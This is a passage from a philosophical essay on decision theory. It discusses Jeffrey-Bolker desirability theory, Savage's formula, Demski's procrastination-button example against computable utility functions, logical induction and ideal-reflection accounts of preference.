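| Tautology | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The barometer does not fall | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.35 | −0.86 |
| It does not rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

d and d′ rank the propositions in the same order. The formula still holds because each proposition's probability multiplied by its desirability is the same as before. For rain, the product is still 0.5 (0.75 × 0.67).

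Since the farmer cares only about rain, she ranks every other proposition by how likely it makes rain. The new numbers triple the odds of rain whatever she learns, which cannot change the order. For example, the odds of rain given a falling barometer are now 12 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With other values of c between −1 and 1, rain could have any probability between 0 and 1, so we cannot infer from her preferences how likely she thinks rain is. We can still infer the relative probabilities of propositions that she ranks equally, and the exact probability of any proposition that she ranks equally with the tautology.

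This freedom goes further than Zynda's replacement of each probability p with 9p + 1, which left events in the same order of likelihood. The farmer originally thinks rain and a falling barometer equally likely, at 0.5 each, but the new numbers make rain more likely, at 0.75 against 0.65. The two descriptions also fail Elliott's test for describing the same psychology, because no rule based only on an event's old probability can turn 0.5 into both 0.75 and 0.65.

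In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey accepted that a person's state of belief corresponds to a set of probability functions. He thought it intelligible that two people with the same preferences have the same beliefs, but he did not insist on it. Joyce rejects that idea because it would mean that the farmer could have no definite opinion about the chance of rain just because her wants were so restrained. He argues that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely.

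### The umbrella again

The indeterminacy is also a problem for Bradley, who wants to recover Savage's theory as a special case of Jeffrey's. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) object that Savage's formula can hold for one pair of functions and fail for another that represents the same preferences. Suppose a walker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain whether or not she takes her umbrella, and that she is equally likely to take it or leave it. Again let a = 1 and c = 0.5.

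| Proposition | P | d | P′ | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves it and stays dry | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| She leaves it and it rains | 0.25 | −1.6 | 0.05 | −8 |
| She takes it and there is no rain | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.225 | −0.22 |
| She takes it and it rains | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.225 | −0.22 |

On the original numbers, Savage's formula gives leaving the umbrella 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.2 and taking it −0.2, so she should leave it. On the new numbers, rain has an overall probability of 0.275. Savage's formula then gives leaving it 0.725 × 1 − 0.275 × 8, or about −1.5, and taking it −0.22, so she should take it. Jeffrey's formula favours leaving it both times. The formulas disagree on the new numbers because P′ makes rain 9 per cent likely if she leaves the umbrella and 50 per cent likely if she takes it, while Savage's formula uses only the overall probability. Under Jeffrey's formula, her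 ranking of propositions is therefore the same whether she thinks the weather is independent of her umbrella or, oddly, depends on it.

Two further assumptions can make the probabilities unique. One is that desirability has neither an upper nor a lower bound. For any c other than zero, cd + 1 would then be negative for some proposition, so c must be zero. Joyce thinks nobody should have unbounded preferences, because a gamble could then have infinite value. Broome replies that Jeffrey's theory does not allow anyone to construct the gamble, because doing so requires assigning artificial probabilities to prizes. But he finds it unclear what is special about unbounded preferences, and he finds Jeffrey's condition for identifying them hard to grasp intuitively.

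Joyce prefers to start from the agent's comparisons of likelihood as well as her preferences, and gives those comparisons their own axioms. For example, if Z is incompatible with both X and Y, she should be at least as confident of X as of Y exactly when she is at least as confident of "X or Z" as of "Y or Z". With some further conditions, these comparisons determine a single probability function. The farmer can tell us directly whether she thinks rain is more likely than a falling barometer. Mongin and Baccelli point out that this gives up the traditional aim of deriving belief from preference. Anyone persuaded by the case of Holmes with Moriarty's mind will not see that as much of a loss.

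### Subjective naturalism

In 2025 Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein gave a different reason for preferring Jeffrey's theory to Savage's. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* treats the agent as part of the world she is thinking about, and imposes two requirements on any theory of her attitudes. The theory should include every proposition she can entertain, including those about herself ("richness"), and nothing that she thinks impossible ("austerity"). Savage's theory meets neither requirement, because his agent has no probabilities for her own acts and has to rank impossible ones. Jeffrey's agent can give "I take the umbrella" both a probability and a desirability, and can leave out whatever she thinks impossible.

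Richness is controversial even as an aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz defended them as meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. Even if we accept the aim, Jeffrey's theory does not quite achieve it. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) concedes that the theory does not represent how an agent identifies her options. The walker's algebra contains both "I take the umbrella" and "it rains", but it does not show that only the first is up to her. Herrmann proposes, roughly, that she regards a matter as under her control when her probabilities for the ways it could turn out follow their desirability.

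One drawback of this austerity is that the averaging axiom rules out any proposition with zero probability, apart from the contradiction. If B had zero probability, "A or B" would have the same desirability as A, but the axiom puts it strictly below A whenever A is better than B. Mongin and Baccelli call this consequence unpalatable, because a player in a game may need to consider moves that she is certain nobody will make. A reader of the 2025 essay raised the related worry that a physical constant must have some exact value, yet each exact value may have zero probability.

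On counterfactuals, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein reply that much useful thinking about what might have been is really about the future. Someone who enters room A and then learns that room B contained $100 says she should have chosen B, and what she has learned may help her choose between similar rooms next time. But this reply does not account for preferences about the present choice. Suppose a woman is certain that she will not betray her friend. "I betray my friend" is then not in her algebra, so she cannot rank it, and the theory cannot represent her as preferring loyalty to betrayal. This is awkward because people are often most certain about what they will do when their preferences are strongest. A defender could insist that nobody should be completely certain of her own conduct, but then austerity excludes much less than it seemed to.

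### How much must an agent rank?

Bolker's theorem requires something the Jeffrey-Bolker framework does not, an algebra of propositions that is complete and atomless. So, like Savage's theorem, it applies only to agents with infinitely many preferences. But Mongin and Baccelli note that economists have since found alternatives to Savage's theorem that work with finitely many states, such as the one Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. For finite algebras of propositions, theorists have shown only that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist, not how far they are unique.

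Mongin and Baccelli also object that Impartiality has no justification apart from its role in the proof. Broome had already conceded that the test for equal likelihood makes sense only if desirability is a probability-weighted average, which the theorem was supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's axiom that the event an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize is no better justified. This is a fair defence of Jeffrey against Savage, but it does not answer someone who doubts both axioms. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, compared Impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Without it, Bolker can still find, for each level of desirability x, a function that separates the propositions worth more than x from those worth less. Impartiality ensures that these functions all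 use the same probabilities.

One response is to do without Bolker's theorem. A reader of the 2025 essay suggested taking the laws of probability and Jeffrey's desirability formula as the axioms. This is simpler, and it doesn't require an infinitely divisible algebra. But it takes for granted the numerical beliefs and desires that people had hoped to derive from preferences.

Jeffrey called a full ranking of propositions "humanly unattainable" and described people's actual rankings as fragments. In his example, an agent ranks A and B equally, both above the tautology, and not-A and not-B equally, both below it. She also ranks C, D, the tautology, not-C and not-D in that order, from best to worst. She has no view about how A compares with C.

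We can infer something about her beliefs from these fragments. The tautology has zero desirability, so the odds of A must equal the badness of not-A divided by the goodness of A. The numbers for B are the same, so A and B are equally likely. C is better news than D, and not-C is less bad news than not-D, so C must be less likely than D. Jeffrey would represent her beliefs by the set of all probability functions that meet these two conditions.

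On this approach, rationality requires that such an agent could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking any axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* attributes this view to most decision theorists. Jeffrey compares it with logic, where a set of sentences is consistent if somebody could extend it to a complete and consistent description. The comparison removes the demand that people rank everything, but it does not supply the missing preferences.

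### Coherence and correctness

Jeffrey was a subjectivist, and Bradley lists him among those who deny that there are objective probabilities or utilities. On that view, the farmer who says that rain is 50 per cent likely is not reporting an objective probability. She is making up her mind about the weather, and not necessarily describing her own attitudes, though the word "subjectivist" may suggest that she is. An observer who attributes a probability of 0.5 to her does describe her attitudes. Bradley thinks judgements of desirability can work in the same way. Someone who asks herself how good a job would be is thinking about the job, and she can judge badly even if "utility" names nothing in the world.

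The theory is subjectivist in a limited sense. Its axioms constrain only how an agent's evaluations fit together, without specifying what she should value. It does not include a subjectivist account of where value comes from. Broome, who is not a subjectivist about value, applies the same axioms to what is better for people.

Jeffrey's wider philosophy holds that opinions need not rest on anything certain. He illustrates this with a listener who knows that the actor on a recording is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. When she hears the voice, her probability for Gielgud rises from about 0.5 to about 0.9, though she could not say what in the voice convinced her. Zynda (2006), in *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, argues that this philosophy can meet two challenges. One is that it is inconsistent to treat probabilities as subjective while regarding some judgements as better than others.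 The other is that decision theory, understood this way, demands only coherence and so cannot tell anyone what she ought to think or do.

There is a good case for agreeing about the first. The listener can regard her new opinion as an improvement because she has heard the voice, without thinking that 0.9 is a fact about the recording. For value, Bradley imagines a hedonist who thinks a cassoulet on a cool evening is the greatest pleasure. A friend who tells him that he has overlooked grilled sea bass by the sea is criticizing how he applies his own values, and does not need to appeal to any others.

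The challenge about normative import is harder to answer. Coherence has some force. Jeffrey points out that someone who gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8 must give "A and B" a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. If she then discovers that A and B are incompatible, she has to change at least one of her opinions, although the theory doesn't determine which. Averaging constrains preferences similarly, and someone who violated it could probably be brought to see her mistake. It is less clear what we could say to someone who violated Impartiality, unless she already accepted that desirability is a probability-weighted average.

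An agent can also have coherent preferences but incoherent beliefs. Joyce shows that if desirability is bounded, an agent's preferences can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms, and agree with her beliefs wherever the preferences settle anything about them, even though those beliefs violate the laws of probability. For example, she might be more confident of X than of Y, and also more confident of not-X than of not-Y. Joyce concludes that rules for rational belief need their own defence. So in Jeffrey's theory, coherent preferences alone cannot justify both the probabilities and the desirabilities.

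### Good news and good choices

Joyce's definition of preference identifies the comparison the theory concerns, but it doesn't explain what makes that comparison true of someone, because "would rather learn" itself expresses a preference between pieces of news. Nor can we easily explain it in terms of choice. A reader of the 2025 essay complained that Jeffrey's agent has to provide a more structured and theory-laden ranking than agents in other theories do. The farmer ranks "it rains" above "the barometer falls", though she can't bring about either. As with the voter who would not install her candidate, offering the farmer the choice would change what she was ranking, because a needle she controlled would no longer be a sign of rain.

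What an agent would prefer to learn about her own action can differ from what she should choose, even when she is in control. Broome describes a case in which a woman and her twin, who thinks very much as she does, must each decide separately whether to act nicely or nastily. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the woman thinks it 90 per cent likely that her twin will do whatever she does, and cares only about her own payoff. The news that she will be nice is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the news that she will be nasty is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But her choice has no effect on her twin's, and she gets more by being nasty whatever her twin does. Most people therefore think that she ought to be nasty, although she would be pleased to learn that she was going to be nice.

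Critics have treated this as a refutation of Jeffrey, who originally advised agents to choose the act with the highest desirability. Broome answers that the theory remains a good account of valuation even if it gives bad advice about decisions, and that "prefer" can have either sense. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* likewise separates the framework from any rule for choosing, since defenders of rival rules can all use the same propositions. These replies save the theory, but they also show that the axioms do not determine what preference is. If the woman prefers being nice in one sense and nasty in the other, Bolker's axioms alone cannot settle which attitude they describe.

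Bradley's own answer is that a preference for A over B is a judgement that A is better, all things considered. This judgement takes the form of a disposition to choose A when both are available or, more generally, to have A be true and not B. Treating preferences as judgements explains why they can be inconsistent, and treating them as dispositions explains how they are connected with action. Bradley accepts that some of these dispositions will never be exercised, as when someone prefers that her grandchildren have happy lives. The twin case is a problem for this account, because there the judgement about which news is better favours one act and the disposition to choose favours the other. He can say that by "better" he means more worth choosing, but then the woman's preference between her acts no longer follows the value of the news.

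Jeffrey's choice of objects makes some accounts of preference easier to defend, although his theory leaves open what preferences are. Hausman thought that Jack could not have a preference between one scoop of ice cream and two, because it would depend on whether he had just had dinner. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of "I eat two scoops" is an average over the cases where Jack has and has not had dinner, so he can prefer it to "I eat one scoop" and change his mind when he remembers that he is full. Likewise, Thoma's tired woman, who makes coffee without considering meetings or the supply of milk, can rank coffee above tea without thinking about either in more detail. The drawback is that her ranking changes with almost everything she learns, so a theorist who wants to predict tomorrow's drink has to know how she revises it.

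## Preference as a process of evaluation

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's ranking changes with almost everything she learns, so perhaps her preferences lie in how she revises it rather than in any finished ranking. Demski develops this idea in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He considers the proposal conservative because it keeps expected utility and rejects only one account of where it comes from.

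### Reductive utility

Demski calls that picture reductive utility. It consists of three claims about a rational agent.

1. Her beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, which he calls worlds.
2. A utility function, which assigns a number to each world, represents her preferences.
3. A computer program could calculate this function.

Each claim has some appeal. If everything consists of some basic stuff, such as quarks, then facts about that stuff determine all other facts, and it is natural to think that beliefs are ultimately about those basic facts. Demski allows a small exception for beliefs about where in the universe one is.

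The second claim explains how people can care about things they will never observe, which they could not do if utility depended only on their experiences. But it also implies that anyone who knew all the physical facts about a world would know how good it was. If there are moral facts, they must follow from the physical ones. If the agent cares about beauty, her utility function must include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

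The argument for the third claim is that an agent has to use her utilities to make decisions, and if her brain does nothing that a computer could not do, it is hard to see how she could use a function that no program can calculate. John Wentworth, commenting on the essay, finds this argument weak. He points out that a general cannot calculate the probability of winning a war from everything she knows, but can tell that some moves make victory more likely. Demski replies that people learn such shortcuts from feedback, and that giving feedback seems to require calculating the real utility at some point. He offers this to explain why the assumption is tempting, not to defend it.

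Demski had heard people defend reductive utility in conversation but had never seen it laid out in print. He later admitted that he had combined several separate issues into a false dichotomy for illustration.

### The button

The third claim is more restrictive than it looks, because a computable utility function must be continuous, meaning that histories which agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Suppose we write the history of a world as an endless string of digits. To calculate utility, a program must take any such string and any margin of error, print a number within that margin of the correct utility, and stop after reading finitely many digits. It gives the same answer for every history that begins with those digits, so the utilities of these histories can differ by at most twice the margin, which can be made as small as we like.

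Demski's example of a preference that violates this comes from the procrastination paradox. An agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10 to her, whichever day she does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day she presses.

Suppose a program calculates her utility to within 1. Given a history of all zeros, it must print a number close to −10 and stop, perhaps after reading a thousand digits. If she instead presses the button on day 1,001, the first thousand digits are the same, so the program prints the same number, but the correct answer is 10. Reading more digits only moves the problem to a later day. Reductive utility therefore rules out a preference that we can describe in one sentence.

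On Demski's rival view, subjective utility, the agent assigns values directly to events, such as "I press the button tomorrow" or "I never press it". Jeffrey called these events propositions, and their values must satisfy his averaging formula. The agent only needs a way to update these values and does not have to derive them from the values of complete histories.

Suppose she gives a probability of 1/4 to never pressing the button and 3/4 × 2⁻ᵗ to pressing it on day t. The probability of a press is then 0.375 on day one, 0.1875 on day two, and so on. All the days after the first have a combined probability of 0.375, so if day one passes without a press, the updated probability of an eventual press is 0.375/(0.375 + 0.25) = 0.6. After n days without a press, this probability is 3/(3 + 2ⁿ).

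| Days without a press | Probability of an eventual press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −4.5 |

These values are coherent. Before the first day, pressing on day one has a probability of 0.375 and a value of 10, and not pressing has a probability of 0.625 and a value of 2. The average is 3.75 + 1.25 = 5, as in the first row. The agent can calculate every figure in the table, although no program can evaluate every complete history. If the decision is hers, she will press the button on the first day, since pressing has a higher value than waiting.

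### Is this still a utility function?

The commenter zulupineapple objected that the example does not count against utility functions. We can define one with only two inputs, "she presses the button at some time" and "she never does", and assign them utilities of 10 and −10. Any program can calculate that. The expected utilities in the table are just these two numbers weighted by their probabilities, so the only difficulty is calculating the probabilities, which Demski's agent needs too.

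Demski answers that an agent builds her picture of the world around what she can perceive. She can see whether she has pressed the button today, but not whether she ever will. He also suggests a richer case, in which she cares about how each day goes as well as about the button, and asks how zulupineapple would simplify that. But he concedes that his essay argued only for a plausible alternative to one view that includes utility functions. That seems right, because if the inputs to a utility function can be as coarse as "she presses the button at some time", the function no longer assigns numbers to worlds, and anyone defending it has given up the second claim of reductive utility.

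The framework that starts from worlds and the one that starts from events may be equivalent. If we start with probabilities and utilities for worlds, we can calculate a value for every event by averaging. Demski has heard that one can also go from values for events to a utility function over worlds, but only by a method that proves the function exists without constructing it. He therefore suspects, but has not proved, that the two frameworks describe the same agents if we ignore computation, and that the event framework describes more of the agents that a computer could implement. Alex Mennen points out that even if the agent's events can always be divided further, we can define worlds as the limits of ever more specific events. Demski accepts this but asks why we should think of utility as a function of those limits when the agent may be unable to calculate it for them.

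One could also keep a utility function over worlds and relax the third claim. Mennen suggests, without endorsing it, that we might require only a program whose successive guesses converge on the correct utility. In the button example, the program could print −10 every day until it finds a press, and 10 from then on. Its guesses are eventually correct for every history, but while the button remains unpressed, nobody can tell whether the current guess is final. This proposal is close to Demski's own view, since the agent only ever has an estimate she may need to revise.

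### Beliefs as prices

Demski's preferred version of his view relies on a theory called logical induction, which concerns agents who have not finished thinking. Ordinary probability theory is too demanding for them because it requires an agent to be at least as sure of any statement as she is of whatever implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then in standard logic every statement implies this, including "1 + 1 = 2". She would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she had never calculated the digit.

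*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats such an agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If she gives the statement a probability of 50 per cent, she will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The traders are programs that use each day's prices to decide what to buy and sell. They must be efficient, which means roughly that their computing time cannot grow explosively as the days go by. A trader exploits the agent if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. She is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits her.

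Many sensible features of belief follow from this condition. If her price for some statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, so her prices must eventually settle. If she kept pricing each of two statements that could not both be true at 70 cents, a trader could sell her one share of each for $1.40 and owe her at most $1. And if there is no quick way to predict the distant digits of π, she will learn to charge about 10 cents for the claim that a given distant digit is a 7.

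Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the laws of probability by the stricter condition that nobody should be able to sell an agent a Dutch book, a set of bets on which she loses whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of π can sell one to anybody who has not. Logical induction rules out only unlimited losses to efficient strategies, so an agent can meet its condition without knowing all of mathematics.

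Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a program can meet it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) summarize the construction in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. The program gives every possible trader a starting budget, keeps the total of those budgets finite, and blocks any trade that could bankrupt its trader. Each day it finds prices at which the traders' orders almost exactly cancel out. At those prices the traders as a group can gain almost nothing, and their budgets limit their losses, so no single trader can become rich without limit.

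Demski applies this to preference by treating the agent's utility as a quantity she is uncertain about, like the output of a program too long to run. At any time she has only estimates of it, conditional on various events. Information about it can take any form, including a judgement about a hypothetical case. Traders who notice that her estimates conflict make money by correcting them, and so gain influence over later estimates. Her values become more coherent over time, but they may never form a complete utility function.

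Treating preference as a process of evaluation addresses Mennen's complaint about the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, that people sometimes change their probabilities by thinking, without learning anything new about the world. It also fits some ordinary cases better than a fixed ranking does. A woman who wonders whether she would like living abroad may change her mind several times in one evening without new information. On this view, these changes are part of her preferences, not errors in reading off a ranking she already had.

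### What logical induction does not guarantee

The method is not practical. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, may take extremely long to show its good properties, and does not make decisions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) later developed a theory of choice for agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), traders in their model bid for the right to make each decision, and the highest bidder makes it.

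A more surprising limitation is that a logical inductor may never press the button. If she gains nothing by waiting, any doubt about whether she will press it later makes her press it now. But suppose the reward for pressing starts at 10 and doubles every day, while never pressing is still worth −10. If she thinks on the first day that she is 90 per cent likely to press the button later, waiting is worth at least 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17, so she waits. If she is equally confident the next day, waiting is worth at least 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 10 = 35, which is more than the 20 she would get by pressing. She could keep waiting forever and end up with −10.

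The procrastinator might not learn from experience that she is never going to press the button. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain why in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They consider programs that never halt, which are like agents who never press the button. A logical inductor learns not to expect such a program to halt within a thousand steps, or within any other number of steps it can calculate. But if nobody can prove that the program never halts, the inductor's probability that it will halt *eventually* stays above zero forever. In the same way, the procrastinator can learn that she will not press the button this year and still believe that she will press it some day. Demski says this belief is false but perfectly coherent.

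The same theorem suggests that she will not procrastinate forever when the gains from waiting shrink. Suppose that pressing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t. On day 100, waiting could gain her at most 0.01, and never pressing would leave her about 20 worse off, so she will wait only if she thinks the chance of never pressing is below about 1 in 2,000. The possible gain shrinks each day. If she were never going to press the button, no sound proof could show that she will, so her probability of never pressing could not fall to zero. The expected loss from never pressing would eventually exceed the gain from waiting, and she would press. Endless procrastination therefore seems to require rewards that keep growing, which many people would find suspicious for other reasons.

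Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh criticize logical induction for not using the connection between particular statements, such as "she presses the button on day 7", and general ones, such as "there is a day on which she presses the button", as probability theory would. They propose letting someone who buys the general statement exchange it for "she presses the button on one of these days", where the buyer chooses a finite list of days. A buyer who believes that she will press the button some day but can never say by when cannot collect. This would penalize the procrastinator's belief, but they acknowledge that the price of such a bet no longer simply measures how likely traders think the statement is.

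### Kosoy's criticisms

In a review of Demski's essay, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that utility functions over physical worlds raise a problem. An agent who discovered that the universe was made of strings and not particles would have to redefine everything she valued. But Kosoy thinks Demski has offered only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent constructs her propositions and how observations change their desirability, and would include a proof that such agents behave well.

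Logical induction provides part of this with its formal language and its condition on how beliefs change. But the language is mathematical, and Demski does not explain how it would express a proposition about friendship, or how an agent would recognize that a new theory of matter was still about the same friends.

Kosoy's next objection concerns Demski's version of the button example, which differs from the one above only in its probabilities. The agent can calculate her expected utilities in both versions because her probabilities follow a simple formula. Suppose instead that somebody writes a computer program by tossing a coin for each digit, and that a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The probability of any history of n days is still easy to define and calculate, because it depends only on what programs do in their first n steps. But the probability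 that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which is called Chaitin's constant and is uncomputable. The agent can add up the chances of a press on each day so far, and the total will rise towards the correct answer, but she can never calculate how far away it still is.

So valuing events directly does not guarantee that an agent can calculate the values she needs. Demski could reply that a logical inductor always has some estimate, whatever the correct number is. This is true, but it relies on logical induction, and his button example illustrates only the easy case. Kosoy remains unconvinced that logical induction solves the general problem.

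She also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. If utility is not continuous, there may be no best plan. When pressing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, for example, every day is better than the one before it, but never pressing is worst. Demski says that an agent in this position should aim to limit its loss. If it presses on day 100, waiting longer would have gained it less than 0.01. He allows such preferences because he does not want a theory of rationality to exclude anything people might value.

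Finally, Kosoy argues that we can keep utility functions if we define them in everyday terms. Someone who cares about people has a rough model of what a person is, and her utility depends on the things that fit that model. Learning physics gives her a more detailed account of how those things behave without changing what she values. Kosoy has her own theory along these lines, although she says it has drawbacks too.

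Demski doubts that any single set of everyday terms would be enough. He imagines someone who understands people partly through classical economics, in which individuals value only their own pleasure, and partly through a hippie outlook, in which people and things have good or bad energy. This person cannot just average the two sets of values, because the outlooks are largely about different things. They have to work out how the outlooks fit together, and Demski sees no reason to think this work must ever end. Kosoy answers that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and sees no reason to expect mathematical principles of rationality to govern how someone reconciles the two outlooks.

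### Preference as a program

Another proposal treats an agent's preference as a fixed computation, a program that calculates utility. The program takes no inputs because it already contains a description of the agent's situation, including her decision procedure. For the woman in the café, it might run that procedure, then print 1 if the result is tea and 0.7 if it is coffee. She decides by working out what the program would print if she chose each drink, then choosing the drink with the higher number.

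The difficulty is that many programs calculate the same thing. A second program might check a very hard theorem, print 0 if the theorem is false, and otherwise do the same as the first program. If the theorem is true, both programs print the same number whatever the agent does. But if she cannot prove the theorem, she may be unable to work out what the second program would print, and so may choose differently than she would with the first.

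A defender can insist that preference is the program and not its result, since the result is a single number and two people whose programs both print 1 do not necessarily want the same thing. This is a fair reply, but it means that two agents who would agree about the value of everything, given unlimited time to think, can have different preferences. That may be the right conclusion if what matters is how they evaluate things. But it makes preferences very hard to attribute, because we could not tell from the woman's choices of tea and coffee which of the countless equivalent programs is hers. One could replace the program with a logical theory, which is a set of statements and everything that follows from them. Many programs would then correspond to one theory, but someone would still have to choose a system of logic.

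### Preferences as patterns in decisions

Both of these views assume that an agent's evaluations help to produce her choices. In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), Gordon Worley instead treats preferences as statistical regularities in the decisions that some process in the brain generates. If the woman orders tea on nineteen mornings out of twenty, her preference for tea is that pattern, and it did not cause any of the orders. Worley uses the word "values" only for whatever the process takes as input. His best guess is that this input is valence, roughly how good or bad something feels, and he suspects that the brain calculates it by trying to minimize errors in its predictions.

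He makes an exception for self-aware agents. Once people notice their preferences, those preferences can cause their choices. For example, a woman who notices that she usually orders tea may come to think of herself as a tea drinker and order it for that reason.

This resembles revealed preference and has the same problem with options a person has never faced. If the woman has never been offered hot chocolate, there is no pattern in her decisions about it. Worley knows that behaviour doesn't reveal every preference, which is one reason he wants to study the process behind it. But if we could learn from that process that she would take the chocolate, it seems more natural to say that she already prefers it than that she will acquire the preference after enough cups.

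A commenter on the agenda objects instead that preferences belong to a more abstract description of the same events as decisions, so they come neither before nor after them. Decisions are also patterns in the behaviour of a physical system, so calling preferences patterns does not distinguish the two. The commenter adds that people do not ordinarily use "values" to mean the inputs to a process in the brain. These points seem right, but they leave Worley with the more modest claim that knowing what somebody usually chooses is different from knowing how she chooses, and may not help us predict what she will do in an unfamiliar situation. Hausman could accept this, since he thinks economists who want to explain choices need to know how preferences form.

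### What could count as a mistake?

An agent with a fixed ranking makes a mistake when she knowingly chooses something she ranks lower. It is less clear what would count as a mistake if she has only a process of evaluation. Logical induction forbids only estimates that a trader could exploit without limit. Someone who priced "1 + 1 = 3" at 90 cents every day for ten years would lose a lot of money, but only a finite amount, and could still be a logical inductor if her later prices were good enough. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the condition holds, so nothing a person thinks during her lifetime could violate it.

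An agent can find errors in her evaluations without waiting for the long run by checking them against one another, for example with Jeffrey's averaging axiom. But coherence alone does not determine which evaluation she should change.

It is also hard to say what makes a process of evaluation a particular person's own. Two logical inductors whose traders start with different budgets may settle on different values for a quiet life and an adventurous one, if no theorem decides the matter. Subjectivists can accept that two people may differ like this, but they need some fact that makes one of these inductors a better description of the woman in the café than the other. The obvious candidate is her disposition to revise her evaluations in certain ways. This improves on the disposition to choose, because she can have it before she has a ranking. Thoma's tired woman, who has never compared coffee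 and tea on a morning with no meeting, may still be disposed to evaluate them in a particular way if asked.

However, people are disposed to revise their evaluations for many reasons. The woman might value tea less after reading about its effect on sleep, after three glasses of wine, or after a blow to the head like the one Holmes suffered. We would like to count only the first as her own reconsideration. Kosoy's position makes this difficult, because if changes in human preferences follow no principles of rationality, all three are just facts about how she changes. Demski's position requires a distinction between good and bad revisions, since he regards reconciling the economist with the hippie as philosophical work, which people can do badly.

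Perhaps a revision is the agent's own if she would trust it in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor trusts its later estimates in roughly this way. If it expects to give a statement a high probability after more computation, it already gives the statement a high probability. The woman in the café might likewise accept whatever she will think after reading about sleep, and reject whatever she will think after the wine. But the theorem is about later estimates that come from the same process, and it assumes we already know which changes belong to that process.

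Trust of this kind would not expose every mistake either. The agent whose reward doubles each day can trust her future self completely and still never press the button. Demski accepts that, in cases like hers, whether she is doing well has to be a matter of somebody's subjective judgement. He has in mind an AI system working for a person, who could look at its behaviour and tell it to press the button now. The woman in the café is not working for anybody, so a subjectivist who wants to say that she is evaluating things badly can appeal only to the judgement she would make herself under better conditions.

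## Preference as the outcome of ideal reflection

Philosophers have described those better conditions in several ways, but they share the view that a person's real preferences are the ones she would have after a specified process of reflection. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire the idea. Mill held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, that option is better for her.

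Most defenders of ideal reflection were trying to define a person's good, or value in general, rather than preference. The difference matters when someone sacrifices her happiness for a friend and would still do so with full knowledge. A theory of well-being has to exclude that preference, which has proved difficult, but an account of preference can include it.

### Facts, advice and imagination

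In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive, or result from, "cognitive psychotherapy." In this process, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. These facts include whatever the science of her day and publicly available evidence support, along with the principles of logic. Nobody may praise, reward or shame her, because Brandt wants only facts and logic to influence her desires. Suppose a man who grew up poor craves money far more than he enjoys it. His craving is irrational if it would fade once he had pictured often enough how little another raise would change his life, and rational if it would persist, however it began.

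Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and without mistakes in reasoning or about the means to his ends. The informed self advises the actual one. A woman who knew everything would not need a map, but she would want her lost, uninformed self to buy one. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that even leading critics think it an improvement to ask what the informed self would want for the actual one.

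In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, so a smoker can desire cigarettes without valuing them. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. The valuer needs an accurate sense of what it would be like, but does not need to know every truth about the world. Lewis's "we" refers to a population, so applying his definition to one person's preferences would require replacing the population with that person.

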